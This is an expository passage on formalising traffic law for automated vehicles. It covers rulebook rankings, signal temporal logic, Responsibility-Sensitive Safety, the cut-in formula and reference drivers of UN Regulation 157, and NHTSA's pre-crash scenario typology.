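Published rankings differ on cases like the lorry. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank progress above staying in lane, so their planner drives round a broken-down vehicle. Wongpiromsarn's example ranks lane keeping above traffic flow, which would leave the car waiting. The order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that combines rulebooks with driving scenarios, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above the rule against driving into oncoming traffic.

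In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, a small change in the ranking changed which vehicle the car hit. They made the planner of a Renault Zoe perceive two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. With a single collision rule, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two, ranking collisions that would be the car's fault above those caused by others. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. It accepted a faster collision to avoid being at fault, and people outside the company might well dispute that priority. Censi and colleagues argue that national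 or global regulation, following public debate, should settle priorities that concern safety and liability.

The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs that might conflict, and Halder and colleagues note that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is often intractable. A complete ranking of the rules resolves every conflict, including unforeseen ones, though it may resolve some badly.

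### From a paragraph of law to a formula

Traffic law uses phrases such as "maintaining safe distance" rather than the positions, speeds and accelerations that software can record. In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues identified this gap as the main obstacle to checking a vehicle's compliance automatically, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. Temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, helps to close the gap. Its operators include "always" (written G, for globally), "eventually" (F, for finally) and "until" (U). For example, a red-light rule might require a car to stay behind the stop line until the light turns green.

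In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated a set of German motorway rules in four steps. The steps for the safe-distance rule are as follows.

1. They collect the legal sources, which here are paragraph 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation and article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. For other rules they also use a legal commentary.
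2. They restate the duty in precise words that a lawyer can check. A car must keep far enough behind the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must restore the distance within a set time, for which they use three seconds.
3. They define each part of that sentence by measurable quantities. For example, one vehicle is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper.
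4. They join the parts into a formula.

In simplified notation, the formula is

G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut-in begins) ⇒ gap > d ).

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ⇒ means "implies", and O means "at least once in the past", here within the last three seconds. So at every moment, if a vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds, the gap must exceed the safe distance d. The exception for cut-ins is in the "if" clause, where *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) also places exceptions.

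The safe distance depends on the car's speed v and the other vehicle's speed w:

d = v² / (2 × 10) − w² / (2 × 10.5) + 0.3 × v.

The first two terms are the stopping distances of the two vehicles, with maximum braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. The last term is the distance the car covers during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. When both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), d is only 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 32 metres. The legal phrase "safe distance" doesn't specify any of these constants, so much of what the rule requires depends on the values chosen.

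### By how much a car keeps or breaks a rule

A yes-or-no answer is too coarse for a planner that must choose the least bad of several violations. Signal temporal logic, a variant of the language, gives each formula a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory meets the condition and negative if not. For the condition "gap > d", the value at each moment is the gap minus d, in metres. "Not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

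In the earlier example, a car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 22 metres per second while the ADS vehicle is travelling at 30. The safe distance is 31 metres, so the margin is −11 metres, but the three-second exception applies. If the ADS vehicle starts to brake after half a second at 2 m/s², it just avoids contact. But three seconds after the cut-in, it is only 2.25 metres behind the other car and still closing, and its margin is −13.5 metres. If it instead brakes at 4 m/s² down to 20 metres per second and holds that speed, the lowest margin after the exception ends is +5.5 metres. Both responses would pass a test that requires only "no collision", but only the harder braking satisfies the formal rule.

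Taking the lowest value also ignores how long a violation lasts. A car that drifts half a metre out of its lane for one second has the same robustness as one that stays there for a minute. Halder and colleagues therefore propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration. An engineer has to choose how to weight the two.

### How human drivers scored

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

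| Rule | Share of vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| Do not overtake on the right, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic flow | 99.79% |
| All evaluated rules together | 36.56% |

The rules on stopping, reversing or turning, and forming an emergency lane all scored 100% only because the situations they cover never arose. Each recording lasted several seconds, so the share of drivers who would comply for a whole journey must be lower still.

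The low figure for safe distance might reflect careless driving or an unreasonable formula. The assumed reaction time is very short for a human, which makes the rule lenient. But a car travelling at 40 metres per second behind a lorry travelling at 22 needs a gap of 69 metres, so a driver who pulls out to overtake at 50 metres breaks the rule, even if the manoeuvre is routine. Either way, a planner that copies human drivers would often break these rules. Maierhofer and colleagues expect automated vehicles to follow them better without disrupting traffic, because they react faster.

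### What researchers have built on the formulas

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extended the German rules to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025), in *No More Traffic Tickets*, argue that developers should keep such rules in one explicit list. They write that many rules in current systems are only implicit in scattered parts of the software, where they are presumably hard to audit.

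Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use robustness as a reward in training. They aim to prevent violations that become unavoidable before the planner can detect them. For example, a car that plans two seconds ahead may start to overtake a long lorry and then reach a no-overtaking sign too late to finish or drop back. They train a neural network to estimate future rule violations from the current traffic, and the planner uses that estimate to choose trajectories. They rank safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the rule against passing on the right third.

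In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving actions and separate software checks them against formal traffic rules. The designers kept the rules out of the model's prompt because the model might interpret them ambiguously. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) applies automatic rule checks to planners in 29 types of scenario. It notes that a planner can score almost perfectly on conventional benchmarks while systematically breaking traffic rules. Its main score combines compliance with reaching the destination, because if a car crashes halfway through a turn, the test doesn't establish whether it would have obeyed the sign.

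The same logic can also describe the test situation. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), language models draft the formulas. In one scenario, a turning car must eventually hit the vehicle under test, but the collision must be avoidable. The turning car may enter the tested vehicle's lane only when that vehicle still has room to brake at 4.5 m/s², according to a distance rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving. This excludes cases like the cut-in that would require braking at 64 m/s² to survive. Schallau and Naujokat use temporal logic in *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* to sort simulated drives into scenario classes and count how many classes the tests have reached.

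### If any risk outranks all progress

Every trip carries some chance of a collision, so a planner that ranks minimizing that chance above everything else would never start driving. No amount of progress could make up for even a one-in-a-billion risk. Even among trajectories that move the car, a strict ranking gives too much weight to tiny differences. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a trajectory with costs of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second ranks above one with costs of 3.006 and 2.

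Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a threshold and count only the risk above it:

counted risk = max(risk − threshold, 0).

All trajectories below the threshold tie on that rule, and lower-priority rules decide between them. Wongpiromsarn illustrates this with a car travelling at 15 metres per second and approaching a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Someone might step into the road, and some of the pedestrians are more likely to if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way.

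| Option | Chance of a collision | Impact speed squared | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | Slight effect on traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | None | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep speed, move 1 m out of lane | 0 | None | Lane keeping |

If the designer accepts a collision chance of 0.1%, the car keeps its speed, because that option breaks no other rule. Under a stricter limit, the car moves out of its lane if the lane rule allows a deviation of one metre, and otherwise brakes hard. Slowing gently is best under some other measures of risk, such as when the limit on the worst possible impact is between 175 and 225.

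The numbers are only illustrative, but the choice of threshold matters a lot. A taxi that accepted a 0.1% risk of collision ten times a day would have a collision about every 100 days. Choosing a threshold also means deciding how much risk to accept for the sake of progress, and ranking was meant to avoid that kind of decision. Unlike a weight on risk, a threshold shows a regulator directly how much risk is accepted, but the planner ignores differences in risk below it. Under a limit of 0.1%, it would choose a 0.09% risk over a 0.001% risk to save a second.

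*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for planning with such thresholds. When the algorithm runs out of computing time, it returns the best policy found so far and a bound on how far that policy can be from optimal. The bound requires knowing how quickly each risk can change as the policy changes, which may be hard to establish for real traffic.

Halder and colleagues use tolerances instead. They divide the violations of each rule into a few levels, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h can count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while 10 km/h counts as worse. Levels also make a ranking easier to compute. In their example, collisions have levels 0 to 1, lack of progress 0 to 6 and leaving the lane 0 to 3. The single number

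32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

then puts trajectories in exactly the same order as the ranking, because the two lower rules can never add up to more than 27. A weighted sum can therefore reproduce a strict ranking if every cost has only a limited number of levels.

Without strict priority levels, large penalty weights do not guarantee that safety comes first. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) describe a planner from the truck developer Torc Robotics that replans ten times a second. It puts safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency in four tiers, with penalty weights that differ by orders of magnitude. They state that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a safety violation. Small violations are especially easy to outweigh because the penalty depends on their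 square. On 150 recorded scenarios, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the human drivers' compliance. On three of the rules, which concern speed limits and staying on drivable surfaces, it was 2.1 to 2.9 points lower.

Engineers could also let the car move by ranking small collision risks equally with delay and merging the two rules. Within that class, however, they would again be using a weighted sum, which trades risk against delay at a set rate.

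### Duties too vague to translate

DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a document from the French transport ministry, distinguishes "simple" or binary duties in the highway code, such as stopping at a stop sign, from "fuzzy" ones, such as merging from a side road without priority or the general duty "do not be surprised and do not surprise others". A formula for that general duty would need a measurable definition of surprise, which depends on what other people expect.

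Maierhofer and colleagues explain that legislators deliberately leave some laws vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. Engineers can replace a vague term with a number, but the number may capture little of the legal duty. In the German formulas, a car with no slow vehicle ahead impedes traffic if it drives at least 15 metres per second (54 km/h) below the speed expected of it. On a stretch without a speed limit, where the formulas use 132 km/h as the expected speed, a car at 80 km/h would comply. That generous margin probably accounts for much of the 99.79% compliance with this rule.

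DGITM concludes that scenarios help most with the fuzzy duties. Experts may be unable to define surprise in general but still agree, watching a particular merge, that the car cut in too abruptly or waited so long that it confused the driver behind. DGITM also describes the most general duties as valuable because they apply to so many situations. It proposes families of scenarios based on caution and courtesy, such as slowing down to let a pedestrian cross or another driver merge, alongside those based on avoiding a collision between two vehicles.

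## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the UN lane-keeping regulation and the collisions that must be avoided

A car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, use this example to argue that an automated car could obey a rule against ever being in a collision only by staying parked. A usable requirement therefore has to specify which collisions the ADS must avoid. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model they developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, requires the car to avoid collisions that it would cause. UN Regulation 157, the first international regulation for approving an ADS, covers collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented.

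RSS interprets the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers cannot prepare for the worst that others could physically do, so they make reasonable assumptions about one another. In RSS, engineers write these assumptions as numbers. The model has five rules: do not hit the vehicle ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid any collision you can avoid without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the rules to agree with human judgement, to let the car drive briskly enough not to block traffic, and to be simple enough that engineers could prove a car follows them.

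### The minimum following distance

The rule about the vehicle ahead requires a gap large enough for the follower to stop in time, even if the leader brakes hard while the follower is accelerating. Let v be the follower's speed and w the leader's. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it accelerates at no more than a, and then brakes at b or harder. The leader brakes at no more than B. The required gap follows from these values in three steps.

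1. During the response time, the follower covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. It then brakes to a stop over a further (v + aρ)² / (2b).
3. Meanwhile the leader stops within w² / (2B).

The gap must cover the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because RSS assumes that the leader may brake harder than the follower. Once their speeds are equal, the leader is the slower of the two from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

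Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². Then

d = 30 + 1 + 32² / 8 − 30² / 16 = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 metres.

If the follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls from 128 to 85 metres and the distance falls to 60 metres. The other values affect the distance nearly as much.

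| Assumptions at 30 m/s | Response | Acceleration | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m |
| Follower brakes harder | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m |
| Follower also responds faster | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| Leader could stop instantly | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | No limit | 159 m |
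| Slippery road, both brake half as hard | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 175 m |

The German safe-distance formula from the previous section has the same form but different constants, and gives 11 metres at this speed. All these distances are calculated correctly, but they differ by a factor of more than ten.

The follower's braking value is the minimum rate at which the car must brake whenever the gap becomes too short, and it can be well below what the brakes can do. A higher value, such as 6 m/s², allows a shorter gap but requires the car to brake harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

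### The proper response and the proof

RSS defines a safe distance lengthwise and another sideways, and treats a situation as dangerous only when two cars are closer than both. Cars side by side, for example, are always too close lengthwise, but they are safe while there is enough room between them sideways. The response RSS requires, called the "proper response", depends on which distance became too short last. If one car is following another, the follower must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, and the leader must not brake harder than B. If the cars are side by side, each must stop moving sideways towards the other.

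For two cars in one lane, the proof that the follower never hits the leader is an induction over time.

1. Before the follower sets off, it has hit nobody, and it may set off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe, no collision can happen, because the gap would have to become unsafe first.
3. At the moment when the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to work in the worst case. The follower therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision.
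4. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe, which returns the argument to step 1.

When there are many cars on the road, software can calculate the limit that each neighbour places on acceleration and obey the strictest. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up for one neighbour and brake for another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that adding a well-meant rule, such as making the car in front accelerate a little when another approaches fast from behind, would invalidate the proof. A car between a fast-approaching car and a braking lorry would then have to speed up and brake at once.

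The developers of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety extend the argument to several lanes, junctions and hidden vehicles, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone complied with the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to check the part about motion along the lane. It also translates the verified model into code for simulations in a way that makes the proof apply to the code.

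If a driver who is breaking the rules steers towards the car, the car must brake or swerve out of the way, even if the other driver is plainly at fault, provided that it can do so within the rules and without creating a new danger. Similarly, a car with a green light has priority over a car stuck in the junction, but it must stop if it has room to, and under RSS it is responsible if it does not.

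### What the proof assumes

The proof fails if another road user exceeds the assumed limits. In the first example, a leader that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² stops 11 metres sooner, and a follower that did only the minimum required would hit it at about 9.5 m/s. Raising the assumed limit guards against this but lengthens every gap. Friction has the same effect on both cars' braking, as the slippery-road row of the table shows, so the software needs a good estimate of the road surface's friction to calculate a safe gap.

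The proof also covers only planning, and a car cannot keep its distance from a lorry it does not detect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, through redundant subsystems that detect objects independently. If two subsystems each fail once in about 32,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Fog or an oddly shaped trailer could make both subsystems fail together, which would make joint failures more frequent than this. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites later work that adds perceptual uncertainty to the rules.

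RSS also compromises on hidden road users. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. It would have to stay that far behind every vehicle in case something stationary was hidden in front, but motorway drivers commonly follow more closely. RSS therefore allows the car to assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance. If that vehicle swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped car, the follower may crash without having broken any rule, while the driver who swerved broke one but avoids the collision.

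Children behind parked cars raise the same problem at low speed. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* estimates that a car prepared for a child to run out at 10 km/h would have to pass a row of parked cars at less than 1 metre per second. It proposes a weaker condition, under which a car that was travelling at a reasonable speed is not responsible if it did not accelerate after the child came into view, then braked, and was on average slower than the child between the child's appearance and the impact.

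Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also worry that developers will tune a system to a fixed list of tests. Mobileye nevertheless used such a list to check the RSS rules. It took the 37 pre-crash scenarios into which the US road safety regulator sorts 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes, and worked out who would be responsible under the rules. The following driver is responsible in the four scenarios with a vehicle ahead, and a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible for doing so. When a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, the oncoming driver alone can be responsible if there was enough room to brake.

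Mobileye concedes that many people would also blame the driver who turned, but argues that RSS might only blame an automated car too often, and never clears one that a person would blame. The exercise is a useful check for gaps in the rules but weak evidence of safety. Mobileye did not run the scenarios with a car or in simulation, and it compared the results with human judgements that it supplied itself. It also left out crashes that involve no other road user, such as those caused by loss of control, vehicle failure or hitting a stationary object, so the 99.4% does not describe what RSS covers.

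### Which collisions UN Regulation 157 covers

Regulation 157 applies to automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. According to the United Nations treaty record (2020), it came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally limited the function to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023, set out in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h.

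The regulation's central requirement is that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If it can safely avoid a collision without causing another, it must do so. This is nearly the same as the fifth rule of RSS. An annex gives guidance on which collisions count as preventable in three motorway scenarios.

- **Cut-in:** a vehicle from the next lane suddenly moves in front of the ADS vehicle.
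- **Cut-out:** the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and may reveal a slower or stationary one.
- **Braking leader:** the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down.

The regulation requires the system to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless it has just cut in and shortened the gap. Up to 60 km/h, the regulation also sets a minimum following distance, which is 1.6 seconds or 26.7 metres for a car at 60 km/h. The RSS formula gives 44 metres at that speed with the values from the first example, so those values are cautious by comparison. Above 60 km/h, national rules on following distance apply.

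A cut-in needs a more elaborate condition, because a driver can cut in so closely that no braking would help. The regulation measures the time to collision when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres inside the ADS vehicle's lane. The system must avoid a collision if

time to collision > u / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where u is the difference in speed in metres per second. Two further conditions are that the other vehicle keeps a constant, lower speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

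The formula describes a vehicle that keeps its speed for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match. It closes the gap by 0.35u before braking and by u² / 12 while braking. Dividing both distances by u gives the times in the formula.

The cut-in from the opening section had a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 8 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. If that is the value at the regulation's measuring point, the threshold is 8 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.02 seconds, so the system must avoid the collision. At the same speed difference, it would have to avoid a collision at any gap down to about 8 metres. With a gap of 10 metres and a speed difference of 16 metres per second, the time to collision is 0.63 seconds and the threshold is 1.68 seconds, so the system does not have to avoid the collision, but it must still try to reduce the harm.

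The same 20-metre cut-in shows how the regulation differs from RSS. With the values of the first example, the RSS distance between a follower at 30 metres per second and a leader at 22 is 129 metres. The 20-metre gap is far shorter, so under RSS the other driver has cut in recklessly and would be responsible for a collision, although the ADS vehicle must still take evasive action if it can. Under Regulation 157, whether the ADS should have avoided the collision depends only on the time to collision, not on the other driver's fault.

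### The two reference drivers

The annex also contains two reference driver models, which simulate a human driver who can only brake. If the model avoids a collision in a simulated scenario, the scenario counts as preventable, and the ADS should avoid the collision too.

The older one represents a "competent and careful" driver. In a cut-in, this driver notices the danger when the middle of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking builds up to its full 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over a further 0.6 seconds. However, the driver does not brake until the time to collision is below 2 seconds. In the 20-metre cut-in, the driver therefore holds speed until the gap has shrunk to 16 metres and then brakes almost as hard as possible, although 2 m/s² would have been enough according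 to the calculation in the opening section.

The newer one, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), brakes in proportion to the danger. It first checks whether the two vehicles' paths will meet if neither driver reacts. If they will, it calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score P rises as the gap becomes too short to cope with the other vehicle braking to a stop. The critical score C rises as the gap becomes too short for comfortable braking to match the other vehicle's present speed. The braking, after a delay of 0.75 seconds, is

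4 × P if C = 0, and 4 + 2 × C if C is above 0,

in m/s². In the 20-metre cut-in, P is 1 and C is 0. The model would brake at 4 m/s², and it would have begun when the other car started to move across, well before it reached the line.

### Four models on the same cut-ins

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre designed the FSM. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared the FSM with the competent and careful driver, the regulation's cut-in formula and RSS. They turned all four into simulated drivers and ran them through the same scenarios.

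| Model | What starts the reaction in a cut-in | Delay before braking | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in formula | Other vehicle is 0.3 m inside the lane and the time to collision is too short | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² |
| Competent and careful driver | Other vehicle has left its usual position in its lane | 0.75 s after perceiving the risk | Up to 7.6 m/s², only below 2 s to collision |
| RSS | Both safe distances are too short | 0.75 s | Up to 7.6 m/s² |
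| FSM | The paths will meet and the gap is too short | 0.75 s | In proportion, up to 6 m/s² |

RSS was applied with an assumed acceleration of 3 m/s² during the response and braking of 6 m/s² by both vehicles, which gives a following distance of 35 metres at 30 metres per second. The FSM was applied with comfortable braking of 3 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² now in the regulation.

The low-speed cut-ins combined starting gaps of 1 to 60 metres, sideways speeds of 0.1 to 1.8 metres per second, and speeds of 10 to 60 km/h for the simulated car and 10 to 50 km/h for the other vehicle. The high-speed set included speeds up to 130 km/h and gaps up to 120 metres. Together, the two sets have nearly 50,000 combinations. The vehicles always started 1.6 metres apart sideways, with the lane marking halfway between them.

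The formula and the competent and careful driver failed in similar cases because both react only to an emergency. RSS and the FSM also avoided collisions in which the other vehicle started far ahead and drifted across slowly. A calculation with the same layout shows why. The simulated car travels at 60 km/h, and the other vehicle, 40 metres ahead, travels at 10 km/h and drifts sideways at 0.6 metres per second. It takes 1.8 seconds to get 0.3 metres inside the lane, and by then the gap is 14.5 metres. The time to collision is 1.05 seconds, below the threshold of 1.51, so the collision counts as unavoidable under the formula. A driver who started to react when the drift began would be braking after 0.75 seconds, with a gap of 29.6 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² would use only 24.1 metres of that gap.

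The comparison may be a little unfair to the competent and careful driver. Mattas and colleagues describe a driver who perceives the risk only after the other vehicle has moved a fixed 0.72 metres beyond its usual position. In the 2023 text of the regulation, that distance is the sideways speed multiplied by 0.4 seconds, which is 0.24 metres in this example. The driver would therefore perceive the risk 0.8 seconds earlier. But if the drift starts from the middle of the lane, the driver would still begin braking about 1.4 metres too late.

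RSS avoided some collisions that the FSM did not, because it brakes harder. But it also crashed in a group of cases where every other model avoided a crash. In these cases, a much slower vehicle close ahead drifted very gradually into the car's path. A car that kept its speed would have passed before their paths met, but the RSS car braked and so had not yet passed when the other vehicle moved across.

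This apparently serious flaw may come partly from how Mattas and colleagues implemented RSS. They required the car to brake whenever the sideways distance stayed too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' definition requires an evasive manoeuvre to avoid the collision if the other vehicle carries on as before. Keeping speed and passing the other vehicle would meet that requirement, but braking into its path would not.

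To see which model best matched human ability, Mattas and colleagues tested the models on the highD motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues also used. They selected cut-ins in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. Since the recordings contain no crashes, a good model should classify all of them as preventable. Mattas and colleagues also checked whether the models reacted needlessly to vehicles that stayed in the next lane. In three recorded examples, drivers slowed before the other vehicle reached the lane marking, and neither the formula nor the competent and careful driver model can reproduce this early reaction.

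*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* reports in its abstract that the FSM was the most suitable of the four models. The FSM's own designers ran the test, using uncalibrated parameters and data that contained no collisions, so the result is better evidence for the value of anticipation than for the FSM's exact numbers. The result still led to the FSM's inclusion in the proposal to amend the regulation.

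### The reference drivers in real near-crashes

An independent test produced less favorable results for both reference drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, applied them to 38 cut-ins in which real drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. The events came from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. The researchers reconstructed each event from video, removed the driver's braking, and let the car continue at constant speed until the model triggered braking and took control.

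The competent and careful driver model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The FSM braked substantially earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement to be part of regulation.

The model's three crashes are weaker evidence than the general delay in braking, which does not depend on a few narrow escapes. Only three of the 685 events from which the sample came were crashes, so the sample consists of events in which the driver avoided a crash, and a model exactly as good as the average driver could crash in a few of them. Olleja and colleagues also left out events in which the driver steered away or was distracted.

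A reference driver who brakes late makes the standard more lenient, because the ADS is excused from avoiding some collisions that real people prevented. Braking early makes the standard stricter, because the reference driver can then prevent more collisions. Since the regulation permits guidance from either model, a manufacturer could use the more lenient one to defend a collision. The system still has a general duty to avoid any collision it can safely avoid, but that duty has no numerical threshold.

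### Objections to both standards

Critics consider RSS too cautious for dense traffic. In *On Safety Verification for RSS Longitudinal Safety Distance Using Prescan Simulator*, Kim and Kim (2023) argue that its long following distances reduce traffic flow, and they propose a modified distance. If cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 metres per second, gaps of 103 metres allow about 1,000 cars an hour in each lane. Gaps of 60 metres allow about 1,660, and gaps of 39 metres about 2,450. Real flows would be lower, because a car following at the minimum distance would have to brake hard whenever the car ahead slowed slightly. Mattas and colleagues had to add a margin for this reason.

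As defenders of RSS can point out, the long gaps come from the values chosen for the formula, and a computer that responds in half a second needs less room than a person. But this does not settle who should accept how much risk so that a road can carry more traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the boundary RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. People still have to choose where that boundary lies, and the formula makes their choice explicit.

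Another objection is that a car can stay blameless and still be in many collisions. Under RSS, the leader in the first example may brake at up to 8 m/s² for no reason, and the follower is responsible for any collision. An ADS that often braked for shadows would therefore comply with RSS even if it were repeatedly hit from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend the rules only as limits for extreme cases, with a separate planner that aims for a comfortable ride and rarely comes near those limits. The RSS duty of evasive action also prevents some collisions that others would cause, but it begins only once a situation is dangerous, whereas a defensive driver tries to avoid such situations. Regulation 157 goes further by explicitly requiring anticipatory behaviour towards vehicles that may cut in.

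The opposite complaint is made about the UN standard, that an attentive human is too low a bar for a machine with sensors on all sides. The regulation partly meets this complaint, because an ADS is expected to prevent some collisions that the reference driver cannot. The cut-in formula allows 0.35 seconds before full braking, against more than a second for the competent and careful driver. An attentive reference driver is also a higher standard than the average motorist, who sometimes looks at a phone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also compares its system with an attentive driver model.

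Even so, a system could match the reference driver in every cut-in and still be more dangerous overall, for instance if it sometimes failed to see stationary lorries. Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that such requirements give little indication of how many crashes an ADS will avoid compared with human drivers. They considered the approach acceptable for a first regulation because that regulation's scope was so narrow, but the UN regulation of 2026 is broader.

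Mattas and colleagues also report a proposal to let the testing authority choose any values within the three scenarios, so that systems cannot be tuned to the tests. An authority that chose at random might pick mostly easy cut-ins, so it would need a measure of difficulty. They suggest first simulating the reference driver in each preventable case and using its trajectory to rate how hard the collision was to avoid.

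## US crash typologies and Waymo's collision tests

The three scenarios in Regulation 157's annex suit a motorway system. A driverless taxi in a city also meets cyclists, drivers who run red lights and cars that back out of driveways, so its developers need a much longer list of scenarios. Police crash reports are an obvious source, because each one describes a situation that ended in a collision. In 2007 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a list of crash situations based on these reports, which Mobileye later used to check the RSS rules. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, combines crash records with other sources to build the tests it runs before its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

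### Sorting six million crashes

*Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts crashes involving at least one light vehicle, such as a car, van or pickup, into 37 scenarios according to how the vehicles were moving and what made the crash imminent. Using a nationally representative sample of police-reported crashes from 2004, it estimates that there were 5.94 million such crashes that year.

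Najm and colleagues meant the list to help developers of crash-avoidance technology decide what to work on, so they grouped crashes by the problem a device would have to detect. A driver who loses control by going too fast may run off the road, hit the car in front or sideswipe a car in the next lane. A device that detected the excessive speed would help in all three cases, so they all count as loss of control.

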